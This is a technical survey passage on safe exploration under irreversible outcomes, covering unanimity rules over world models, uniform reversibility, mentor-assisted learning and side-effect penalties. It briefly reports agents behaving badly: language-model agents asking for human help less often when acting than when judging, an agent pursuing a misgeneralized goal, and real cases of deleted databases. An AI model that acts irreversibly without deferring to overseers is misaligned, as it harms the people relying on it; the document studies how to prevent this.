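In the second simulation, Hilly Jumper, the robot can jump by at most 0.3, and the slopes are too steep for it to climb back once it goes past about 6.6 on either side. Random jumping did not strand the robot, because small jumps rarely took it far. It also did better than choosing at random among the safe actions, so the safety test here slowed the robot down without preventing any accident. The full algorithm beat every alternative but did not find the whole safe region within 600 actions. A version that aimed directly at enlarging the safe set reached $-6.2$ on one side but only 1.7 on the other, then stayed near one edge from about the 220th action to the end of a 2,000-action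 run.

Both worlds have a single dimension. Bıyık and colleagues' algorithm has to explore the edge of the safe set, and they point out that the number of states on that edge grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The algorithm also requires a deterministic world. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the return test to worlds with chance events, where a random slip may carry the agent outside the desired set. A state can still pass if the agent has a path back from wherever the slip takes it.

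### Two ways back

$R_m(a)$ is the chance of return under the best plan for model $m$, so the unanimity rule stated above allows a different plan for each model. This leaves a gap, because the agent does not know which model is true.

Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely models. An agent can move from a start state to a state B. The way back from B is the upper path in one model and the lower path in the other. Since each model contains a guaranteed way back, $R_m(a)$ is 1 in both, and the move passes the rule at any safety level. But an agent at B has to choose a path without knowing which one leads back.

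| Chance of getting back from B | Upper path is right | Lower path is right |
|---|---|---|
| Take the upper path | 1 | 0 |
| Take the lower path | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best plan for each model | 1 | 1 |

No plan the agent can follow matches the last row. The best the agent can guarantee in both models is 0.5, by tossing a coin.

The two versions of the rule differ in the order of "every" and "some". The first requires that for every model there is a plan:

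$$\text{for every } m \text{ there is a } \pi \text{ such that } \Pr\nolimits_m(\text{back} \mid a, \pi) \ge \delta.$$

The second requires that there is one plan for every model:

$$\text{there is a } \pi \text{ such that, for every } m, \; \Pr\nolimits_m(\text{back} \mid a, \pi) \ge \delta.$$

An agent doesn't know which plausible model is correct, so it needs a single return policy that works in all of them. Moldovan and Abbeel's probability-based definition already requires a single return policy for the same reason. Bıyık and colleagues' algorithm also provides one because, for each safe state, it finds an action that brings the robot closer to home in every plausible model. After each move, the robot observes its state and takes the action for that state.

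The example depends on the wrong path being a dead end. If the agent could return to B, "try the upper path, then the lower one" would be a single plan that works in both models. If there were a signpost at B, "follow the sign" would be another. So the two versions of the rule differ only if the agent has to make an irreversible choice before it can tell which model is correct.

Suppose an agent could undo a merge of customer records using either the merge log or last night's backup. In one model, the log is complete and the backup is damaged; in the other, the log is incomplete and the backup is intact. If starting either recovery destroys what the other one needs, each model contains a way back, but no single recovery plan works in both. The agent should test the log and the backup before it merges anything.

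Averaging the two futures does not help. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner given only the mean future cannot avoid an irreversible outcome, meaning a set of states that the agent cannot leave and that does not contain its goal. In the example, averaging the upper and lower paths gives a route that neither model contains.

### One plan for many starting states

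Researchers in automated planning study the same distinction under the name of uniform reversibility. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning*, introduced the term for an action that the agent can undo with one fixed sequence of actions, the reverse plan, regardless of the state in which it acted. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, define it formally. Write $\gamma(s,a)$ for the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma(s,\pi)$ for the result of a whole plan. An action is reversible over a set of states if each state $s$ in the set has a plan $\pi$ with

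$$\gamma(\gamma(s,a),\pi) = s,$$

and uniformly reversible if the same $\pi$ works for all of them. Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024), in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, note that the formal difference lies in "the order of universal and existential quantifiers", which is the difference between the two versions of the unanimity rule.

Planning theory varies the starting state and keeps the model fixed, but doubt about the state and doubt about the model are interchangeable here. An agent can treat an unknown fact, such as which path leads home, as part of the state. Two models that disagree about that fact then become two starting states, and a fixed sequence of actions that works from both is a uniform reverse plan.

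How strict this requirement is depends on which states the agent includes. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) makes the set of states an explicit part of its definition of reversibility. The set can contain every conceivable state, or only those the agent can reach from its starting point. A larger set gives a stronger guarantee, but fewer actions qualify as reversible.

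Chrpa and colleagues prove a simple test for the most demanding case, in which one reverse plan must work from every state where the action is possible. They assume that each variable has at least two possible values and that the action changes only variables it checks beforehand. The action is then reversible in this sense exactly when some reverse plan involves only the variables that the action checks. If the plan relied on any other variable, the action would also be possible in some state where that variable had a different value, and the plan would fail from there.

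Chrpa and colleagues give the example of a truck that drives from A to B on a one-way road. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, the truck can always get back, wherever its packages are. But if trucks can enter only free locations, the way back depends on C being free. The drive from A to B does not require this, so it is no longer uniformly reversible over all states. They restore uniform reversibility by defining a version of the drive that is possible only when C is free.

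An agent can use the same method by checking, before it acts, the facts its return plan depends on. In these planning models nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the result of the check stays valid. But on a real road, another truck might park at C after the check.

A single plan can also fail because the agent does not know which state to return to. In an example from Med and colleagues, an agent tosses a coin that is lying on a table. The agent can undo the toss by tossing again until the coin shows its starting side, so there is a way back to each starting state. But when the coin shows heads, a single policy must either stop or toss again, and the right choice depends on the starting side. An agent that keeps no record of that side has no uniform way back, even though it can see the coin perfectly well.

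Requiring a single reverse plan can make reversibility easier to check as well as safer to rely on. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) studies action templates, such as loading any package onto any truck. It proves that, for a fixed collection of objects, deciding whether a template is reversible is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory a program needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Deciding whether one reverse plan works in every state is only PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows at most polynomially.

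### Weak, strong and cost-bounded reversal

When actions have several possible outcomes, an agent with a single model faces a similar choice between weak reversibility, where a return is merely possible, and strong reversibility, where a policy guarantees it. Med and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of airing a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and no action in the model can repair it, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. In a second version, the window can break only if the door is open. Closing the door first and then the window is certain to work, so airing the room is strongly reversible.

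A weak way back works only if events turn out favourably, so it does not satisfy the unanimity rule when the agent requires certainty. A strong way back is guaranteed, but the guarantee may depend on unlimited retries. Canonaco and colleagues separate these cases by giving each action two reversal budgets.

The weak budget is the lowest cost of a successful return from the action's worst outcome. For the shopping agent's order it is 12, the cost of going back once the order has shipped, because the agent does not control whether it ships. The strong budget is the most a return plan could cost, whatever happens. The order's strong budget has no upper limit because the item may keep selling out. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1, because the agent either removes the item from the cart or, if it sold out before being added, searches again.

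Having no upper limit matters more when the agent has several models. The guarantee that it will eventually get the item back into its cart assumes that the item does not sell out every time. If the agent cannot rule out that the shop has discontinued the item, then in that model it will go on searching for ever, and the unanimity rule should reject the order. A strong budget with a finite limit does not rely on endless retries. For an agent that can afford to spend at most $k$ on going back, a cost-bounded unanimity rule would accept an action if

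$$\text{there is a } \pi \text{ such that, for every } m, \; \text{the highest possible cost of return under } \pi \text{ is at most } k.$$

The limit $k$ also excludes ways back that exist but are too demanding to use. Canonaco and colleagues propose that an agent ask for human approval before taking an action that has no acceptable bound.

### How much the rule forbids

The obvious objection to the unanimity rule is that it can forbid nearly everything. An agent that must prove actions reversible has to reject any action for which it lacks a proof, and proofs are hard to find even when the model is fully specified. Of the 1,871 benchmark actions that Canonaco and colleagues tested, 158 were certainly irreversible, but their tests could not classify another 813. A strict agent would be limited to the 383 actions with a finite strong budget, which could be undone in at most two steps when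 every step cost 1.

If an action must be reversible in every plausible model, a single pessimistic model can block it. Moldovan and Abbeel's Mars rover had no policy that met a safety level of 1. Its model used a bell curve for the height of unseen ground, which gives some probability to a slope of any steepness. If the plausible set contains every model with a probability above zero, it will always include one in which the way back is too steep to climb.

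The rule therefore needs an assumption that excludes some models, and its results depend heavily on that assumption. The jumping robot could extend its safe region from 3 to 4.5 before leaving home because it was given the true value of $L_s$, which was 3. With a more cautious value of 6, the same calculation would have stopped at 3.6.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, work out how far such an agent can safely explore. They define safety as staying within fixed limits for ever, rather than returning home. Their agent finds the largest zone where it can stay within those limits whichever plausible outcomes occur. It explores the whole zone, uses the data to rule out some of the outcomes it had thought possible elsewhere, and looks for a larger zone. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks from one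 round to the next, and that it cannot grow unless data from inside it can rule out outcomes beyond its edge, so some form of continuity is necessary. Once neither the zone nor the model changes any more, the agent cannot safely explore further without a stronger assumption about continuity. The final zone may leave out some of what is truly safe.

In one test, Yang and colleagues had the agent control an object by changing its speed while keeping both its position and speed within limits. The task's true continuity constant is 1.73, but they varied the value the agent used.

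| Continuity constant used | Rounds before exploration stopped | Share of the truly safe zone explored |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

Overestimating the constant by 10 per cent only slowed the agent down, but overestimating it by 16 per cent stopped exploration almost at once. The agent was similarly sensitive to what it knew at the start. It explored the whole safe zone when it began with exact knowledge of a small region around its resting point, but only 0.44 per cent when that region was slightly smaller. The task uses a coarse grid of whole numbers, which may make the change more sudden than in other tasks. Still, a small difference in assumptions may determine whether an agent following the rule can do everything that is safe or almost nothing.

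Starting with a trusted return plan can make the rule less restrictive. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a single cautious fallback policy in advance and assumes that this policy keeps expected total harm within a set limit under every plausible model. The agent is free to try better policies, but before each action it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the fallback. If the total would reach the limit, it switches to the fallback. The agent doesn't have to show that it could undo each action, only that it could still switch to the fallback without reaching the limit. In simulations and on real hardware, this method was safer and performed better than earlier ones. Its guarantee concerns expected total harm, so it suits many small harms better than a single irrecoverable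 loss.

### When the true model is missing

Agreement among all the plausible models gives no protection if the true model is not one of them. This would happen with the customer records if no model included the dropped fields. It has happened in real cases where databases were deleted.

The guarantees above all depend on a condition that rules out this possibility. Yang and colleagues require the set of possible outcomes for every action to include the true one, which they call being well-calibrated. Wendl and colleagues assume the same of their plausible models, with high probability. Bıyık and colleagues need continuity constants at least as large as the true ones. In Hilly Jumper, no single constant holds everywhere because the slopes get steeper without limit, so they used one that holds around the central region.

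An agent can reduce this risk by treating more models as plausible, but the rule then forbids more actions. In Yang and colleagues' speed-control task, the guarantee no longer holds if the agent uses a constant below 1.73, and at 2.00 the agent can explore almost nothing. Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it until a reasonable solution appears, without going below the true value. An agent that does not know the true value cannot tell when it has gone too low, because the safe zones it finds keep growing as it lowers the constant.

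Yang and colleagues add that data from the real system can help to estimate the constant. This might go wrong for the jumping robot. On firm ground, two robots that start one unit apart and make the same jump land one unit apart, so the robot would estimate $L_s$ as 1 from any jumps it makes there. Suppose it adds a safety margin and uses 1.2, when the true value is 3. When it repeats the calculation that gave 4.5 before, the safe region grows from 3 to 5.5, then to 7.6, then to 9.3, all before the robot has left home. The algorithm would allow it to jump straight from 0 to 9.3, where the mud is too deep for it ever to move again.

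## Asking for help when no action passes

An agent that follows the unanimity rule may find that every available action is permanent in at least one plausible model. It could then relax the rule and take the action that comes closest to passing, or it could treat the disagreement as a sign that it knows too little to choose and ask somebody who knows more.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which only asking helps. An agent has two actions. In one model, action $a$ gives a reward of 1 every time, while action $b$ leads to a state that gives no reward forever. In the other model, the effects are swapped. If the agent finds the two models equally likely, both actions score the same under averaging and under the worst-case rule, and the unanimity rule rejects both. The agent cannot safely experiment because a wrong first try is permanent, but it can choose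 correctly after one answer from someone who knows which action is safe.

Canonaco and colleagues use the same idea when they have an agent seek human approval for actions whose return cost has no acceptable bound. But people's time is limited, and an agent that asks about every step saves them no work. Asking therefore helps only if the agent can ask rarely and still avoid permanent mistakes.

### Avoiding catastrophe with few questions

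Kosoy proves that an agent can ask rarely and still do well where some mistakes are permanent, given a reliable adviser and a finite list of world models that includes the true one. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) look for a guarantee that does not need such a list. They use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. At each of $T$ steps, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's score is the product of the chances for the actions taken over all $T$ steps. The agent never observes these chances, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own.

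If the share of steps on which an agent asks for help shrinks to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never would. The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use the mentor's answer about one section to tell which action is safe in the next.

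Suppose the agent meets a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. If each wrong choice has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding one is well under 1 in 10,000.

The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. Formally, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies with a finite "dimension", which limits how arbitrarily those policies can vary between situations. For example, a doctor might treat every patient whose reading is above some cut-off, and each answer the doctor gives would help the agent locate that cut-off. For such classes, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm whose regret and share of steps spent asking for help both shrink to zero as $T$ grows.

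Their score measures only how well an agent avoids catastrophe, so a surgical robot that never operated might do very well. They left open whether their approach could also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent.

### Doing as well as the mentor

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it can. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and gets a single attempt. Some states may be unreachable from others, and there may be infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice. Each action brings a reward $r$ between 0 and 1. Regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state:

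$$\text{Reg}(T) = E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^m_t, a^m_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here $s^m_t$ and $a^m_t$ are the states and actions of a mentor working alone, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the agent's. Some earlier guarantees compared the agent with a better policy only in the states the agent had reached. Under those guarantees, an agent stuck in a state with no exit and no reward would count as a success, since no policy could do better from there. Under the definition above, an agent that gets stuck at the first step while the mentor keeps earning 1 per step has a regret of $T-1$.

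Regret grows more slowly than time if $\text{Reg}(T)/T$, the average shortfall per step, shrinks to zero. An early permanent mistake can add regret proportional to $T$, so the chance of such a mistake has to shrink to zero as well. If the number of questions also grows more slowly than time, the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues achieve both goals at once. Either is easy alone, since an agent can limit regret by copying the mentor at every step or limit questions by never asking.

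When $n$ numbers describe a state, regret and the number of questions both grow at most roughly in proportion to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For example, when $n=1$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about $T^{1/4}$ mistakes, each adding at most about $T^{-1/2}$ to its risk of catastrophe. Over 10,000 steps, that is 10 mistakes at 0.01 each, for a total risk of 0.1. Over 100 million steps, it is 100 mistakes at 0.0001 each, so the total risk falls to 0.01 even though the agent makes more mistakes. Regret, the shortfall in reward, is at most about $T$ times the total risk, or $T^{3/4}$.

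The results are much weaker when a state takes more numbers to describe. Again leaving out constants, the formula gives these figures:

| Numbers describing a state | Share of a million steps spent asking | Steps needed for a share of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{22}$ |

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that data collected in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions. The theorem shows that safe learning with a mentor is possible, but few real situations can be described with only ten numbers, so it does not show that the number of questions would be manageable in practice.

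### The assumption that carries the proof

The theorem assumes that the mentor is available at every step and always does the same thing in the same state. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, knows a learnable class containing the mentor's policy, and can measure distances between states perfectly. For some classes, the states also must not be too concentrated in a few places.

The proof depends most on a further assumption called local generalization, which is that advice for one state remains nearly as good in similar states. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action there, then for some constant $L$ and all states $s$ and $s'$,

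$$\big|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

Plaut and colleagues assume that when an agent uses a mentor's advice from another state, the added risk is at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. If the agent borrows advice only from states within a distance $\varepsilon$, a mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to its risk. They call the assumption vital, because without it avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the mentor's policy is otherwise learnable.

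Bıyık and colleagues' jumping robot also relied on continuity, and could strand itself if its constants were too low. Here the agent does not need to know $L$. It sets $\varepsilon$ to $T^{-1/(n+1)}$, which becomes small enough for any $L$ if the run is long enough. However, the bound on regret is proportional to $L$, so where risks change abruptly, the agent needs a much longer run before the guarantee is useful. It cannot work out how long without knowing $L$.

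### When the agent asks

Before each step, the agent works out what it would do unaided. It then finds the nearest earlier state in which the mentor, when asked, took that same action. If that state is more than $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks and copies the mentor. Otherwise it usually acts on its own, but it sometimes asks at random to keep learning the mentor's policy.

Unlike this trigger, Kosoy's involves comparing world models. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each combining a world model with a model of its adviser. It takes an action on its own only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Because Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap, this amounts to a unanimity rule that also lets the agent ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoid such lists because the list must include the true model, and a finite list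 is unrealistic in many settings.

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a weighted mixture of all computable environments. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of $-M$, a large loss that it has never experienced. If the agent assigns probability $p$ to receiving $-M$ for ever, its expected average reward is at most $1-(M+1)p$. It hands control to a mentor whenever this expectation falls to $-1$ or below, so if $M$ is 99, a 2 per cent chance is enough. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a large enough $M$, the agent never causes a simply describable event before a mentor has done so. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so the method would need an approximation.

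Comparing models and measuring distance can lead to different decisions about whether to ask for help with the customer records. An agent that compares models won't ask about the move if all its models omit the fields that the new store drops. An agent that measures distance will ask, because it has never moved records to that store. But distance measures only lack of experience, which is often, but not always, why models disagree. Once the mentor has approved one move, this agent will treat similar moves as familiar, even if its models still disagree about them.

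Both kinds of trigger are fixed rules, whereas agents built on language models often have to judge for themselves when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tested this judgement by withholding information the agents needed. Models that passed 75 to 89 per cent of tasks with complete information passed only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide whether to ask. Further training improved one model's judgement, and the gains carried over to other domains. In *DelegationBench* (2026), every model stopped to ask less often when acting than when judging proposed actions. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that gives good answers about when to ask will ask in practice.

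### A mentor with the wrong model

The person who answers also relies on a world model, which may omit the same loss as the agent's. Plaut and colleagues allow for an imperfect mentor by measuring regret against the mentor's own performance, so an agent that copies the mentor into a permanent loss has no regret. Matching a mentor who takes a one-in-a-thousand risk at every step gives little protection over a long run, because the risks add up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application that lacks one. The choice of mentor depends on which failure people fear most. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) suggests a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

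Cohen points out that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, yet be very unlikely to carry it out because it is so complicated, so it is safer to ask "What would you do here?" than "May I do this?". The mentors in these theorems answer the first question, and Ebtekar and Cohen note that theirs need to know only one safe action. A person who approves or rejects an agent's plan has to spot the danger in it, which is harder.

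Even so, a mentor may have to act in a state that the agent created and the mentor would never have entered. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this and say that researchers still need to study how feasible it is for mentors never to cause a bad event.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which a program learns to correct an expert's answers instead of adopting them as given. Its guarantee includes the errors the program makes while learning the corrections, so the method suits repeated, tolerable errors better than a single permanent one. None of these methods helps if the agent and the mentor are both confident and wrong about the same permanent effect. People do misjudge what can be recovered, as a founder and a provider did in real cases of deleted databases.

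### Answers that come too late

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor answers before anything else happens. In practice, a merge log may be overwritten while the agent waits.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that put their questions to the same person, who is only sometimes available. While an agent waits, it can search records for the answer or do work that does not depend on it. They find that an agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, because the person can answer while the agent works. In 864 simulated cases, their method for coordinating questions cut average costs by 18 to 31 per cent compared with three standard rules.

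However, they treat delay as a fixed penalty per period. This suits the double billing, where each night adds another batch of wrong bills, but not an option that expires. If the person is available in one period out of five, at random, and the merge log will be overwritten after three periods, the chance of an answer in time is $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49 per cent.

When no mentor is available, an agent might do nothing instead. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow an existing policy, at the risk of unlimited loss, or abstain. They prove that caution is necessary, but that no algorithm can guarantee that the agent's average shortfall will shrink to zero if every situation is far from the familiar ones. The agent learns nothing by abstaining and cannot experiment safely. Their model always gives abstaining a reward of 0, which excludes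 cases where waiting is harmful.

Somebody could also repair the damage afterwards. The agent in *When to Ask for Help* asks for a reset when it thinks it is stuck, and on some simulated tasks it needed only about 100 interventions in 3 million steps. This works if a person can undo the effect, for example by putting back an object the agent knocked off a table. These papers don't cover cases where nobody can undo the effect and the answer may come too late. The agent then has to compare acting with waiting, using the same models that disagreed.

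### Situations that look alike

Two situations may be almost identical except for the feature that makes an effect permanent. Plaut and colleagues discuss this problem using spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalization might fail when size is described as a single number. They argue that a better description would not treat the two spots as similar. The agent does not need to construct this description itself, as long as it can obtain the distance to the nearest familiar state.

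This reply makes the assumption easier to satisfy, but it makes the measure of distance harder to define. Suppose two customer databases have the same size and layout, but one field is empty in the first and full in the second, and the new store will drop that field. If the mentor has approved moving the first, an agent that compares only size and layout will move the second without asking. To distinguish them, the measure would have to give weight to that field, which requires some idea of what the store might lose. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that measuring distance perfectly amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is a major open problem.

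Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe a similar failure in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agent tended to run past the coin to the right-hand wall. Asking an expert program for help improved its results, but when it asked because it was unsure how to act, it mostly asked at the wall, after passing the coin. Asking at random times worked significantly better, and about as well as using a detector of unusual observations.

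To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained separate programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. A program given the game's images asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. One given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it. They concluded that the agent did not represent the coin at all. The agent could earn its training reward by running right, without representing the coin.

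For the same reason, an agent could miss a field that no earlier move had dropped. Random questions help because they do not depend on the agent noticing anything unusual. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm includes some, but at a lower rate on longer runs, which makes them less likely to reveal a feature that the agent cannot perceive.

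## Letting what people value decide what counts as the same state

Testing the customer database cannot settle whether losing the record numbers matters, because the models that disagree about this predict the same test results. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, argues that deciding which states count as the same requires human preferences. If physical facts were enough to decide it, an agent could investigate this disagreement like any other.

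### The bucket and the pool

In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket at the pool's edge holds water with a slightly different balance of salts. The robot's fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way.

In Armstrong's example, if the bucket holds ordinary water and people care only about having roughly that much of it, the kick is reversible, because the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If somebody has balanced the salts for an industrial process and the exact balance matters, reversing the kick takes a lot of difficult work. If the water comes from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, and she cares about the particular molecules, nobody can reverse it. A robot could predict the path of every drop and still be unable to determine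 which of these cases it was in.

In Armstrong's view, almost every action is strictly irreversible because it closes off some possibilities forever. When people call an action reversible, they mean they can get back to a state similar enough that they don't care about the difference.

The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the contents and getting across quickly is valuable. Armstrong later added a paragraph explaining why the cautious choice, walking round the bucket, does not work as a general policy. Almost any action would do large and permanent harm under some conceivable set of preferences, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing.

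The unanimity rule has the same problem if the plausible set includes a model for every conceivable same-state relation. Under one of those relations every molecule counts, so even standing still would fail the rule, because some of the pool's water evaporates while the robot waits. No measurement of the pool will rule that relation out.

### Counting lost options

Requiring an exact return to the starting state causes problems even in very simple worlds. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested a robot on a small grid in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). The robot has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, and the robot can push it back from there. But after pushing it back, the robot is on the other side of the box, so the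 world never returns exactly to its starting state.

A penalty for making the starting state unreachable is therefore at its maximum whichever way the robot pushes the box. It gave the robot no reason to take the longer route, and the robot pushed the box into the corner. The penalty is also the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

One remedy would be a same-state relation that ignores where the robot is standing. That would suit the box, but it would be useless for a Mars rover trying not to get stranded, whose own position is what matters. Krakovna and colleagues chose a different remedy, which is to count all the states that an action makes harder to reach. They define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

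$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, this is the best available chance of ever reaching $y$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, slower routes count for less. Relative reachability compares the current state $s_t$ with a baseline $s'_t$, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing, and averages the losses over the set $S$ of all states:

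$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

The penalty subtracts $\beta$ times this amount from the robot's reward, where the designer chooses $\beta$. Pushing the box into the corner removes every state in which the box is anywhere else, while pushing it to the right removes far fewer. With this penalty, the robot took the longer route.

However, the average is taken over a list of states that somebody has to choose. Suppose a model of the pool has only two states for the bucket, full and empty, and $\gamma$ is 1. The robot can reach both states whether it leaves the bucket alone or kicks it, because it can refill the bucket after a kick, so the penalty for the kick is 0. Now suppose the model has three states: a bucket with the original salts, a bucket with the pool's salts, and an empty bucket. If nobody can remake the original mix,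 the kick makes one of the three states unreachable, and the penalty is 1/3.

Discounting adds the intermediate case. This example uses $\gamma = 0.99$ and assumes that refilling the bucket takes one step and remaking the salts takes 100.

| States in the model | Steps to restore the original state | Cost of the kick |
|---|---|---|
| Full, empty | 1 | 0.005 |
| Original salts, pool salts, empty | 100 | 0.21 |
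| Original molecules, other water, empty | No way back | 0.33 |

If the short cut earns the robot 2 points of reward and $\beta$ is 10, the robot loses 0.05, 2.1 or 3.3 points for kicking the bucket, depending on which states its model has. It should therefore kick the bucket if its model has only the states full and empty, and walk round it otherwise.

The result also depends on how finely the model divides the states that are lost and the states that remain. Suppose again that $\gamma$ is 1 and nobody can remake the original mix. Suppose also that the model distinguishes eight temperatures of the original water, all of which the robot can produce by heating or cooling it, but only one temperature of the pool water. The kick then removes eight of the ten states, for a penalty of 0.8 before scaling by $\beta$. If the model instead has eight temperatures for the pool water and one for the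 original, the penalty is 0.1. At a $\beta$ of 10 these become 8 points and 1 point, so the robot would reject a short cut worth 2 points in the first case and take it in the second. A designer is unlikely to choose such a lopsided list on purpose, but a program that learns its own states might divide familiar things more finely than unfamiliar ones.

Krakovna and colleagues note that the exact calculation is practical only for very small worlds, and suggest using a set of representative states in larger ones. The choice of representatives would then determine which losses count.

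Another choice is the baseline, the state with which the robot compares the present. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot may try to stop changes it didn't cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and a robot with this baseline took the dish off the belt because eating the sushi couldn't be undone. Comparing the present with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing removed that incentive. Under this second baseline, kicking the bucket would do no lasting harm if somebody was about to empty it into the pool. But this baseline is not always sensible. If a robot driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash, so spilling coffee on the seats would count as no loss.

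### Weights on states and on goals

Victoria Krakovna replied to Armstrong that a designer can tell the buckets apart in two ways. One is to set $\beta$ according to how much the task matters. If the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire, a low $\beta$ lets it kick the bucket even if this causes a permanent loss. The other is to weight each state, so that losing access to some states is penalized more than losing access to others.

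Weights can replace a same-state relation. If the weights add up to 1 and $\gamma$ is 1, the penalty for the kick equals the weight the designer gave to the original salts. A weight of zero gives the same result as a model with only the states full and empty, and a weight of 0.9 makes the robot walk round in almost all circumstances. Weights also allow for people who care a little about a difference, which a yes-or-no relation does not. But a designer can put weights only on distinctions that the model makes, so no choice of weights will protect the salts in a model with only the states full and empty.

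Krakovna added that a robot might find the weights without asking anybody, by inferring preferences from how people have arranged things. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that people have been walking round it. That could help with a labelled bucket on a shelf, though less with a plain one at the edge of a pool. Krakovna did not object that the weights would still represent human preferences either way. The aim was for such a measure to need less information about preferences than learning human values in general would. Armstrong replied that they then fully agreed.

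Alexander Turner, whose own measure builds on relative reachability, rejected the framing. Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a list of $k$ goals, each with its own reward function. If $V_i(s)$ is the most reward that an agent in state $s$ could collect by pursuing goal $i$, the measure is the average change in this figure between the baseline and the current state:

$$\text{impact} = \frac{|V_1(s_t) - V_1(s'_t)| + \dots + |V_k(s_t) - V_k(s'_t)|}{k}.$$

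Turner's measure reduces to something close to relative reachability if each state has one goal, which is to reach that state. But its goals can also concern what the agent observes rather than what the world is made of, so the designer need not decide whether molecules belong in the state. Turner wrote that the measure gives little weight to literal reversibility. Its purpose is to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. Turner expected a reasonably far-sighted agent to walk round the bucket, because kicking it would disturb most goals.

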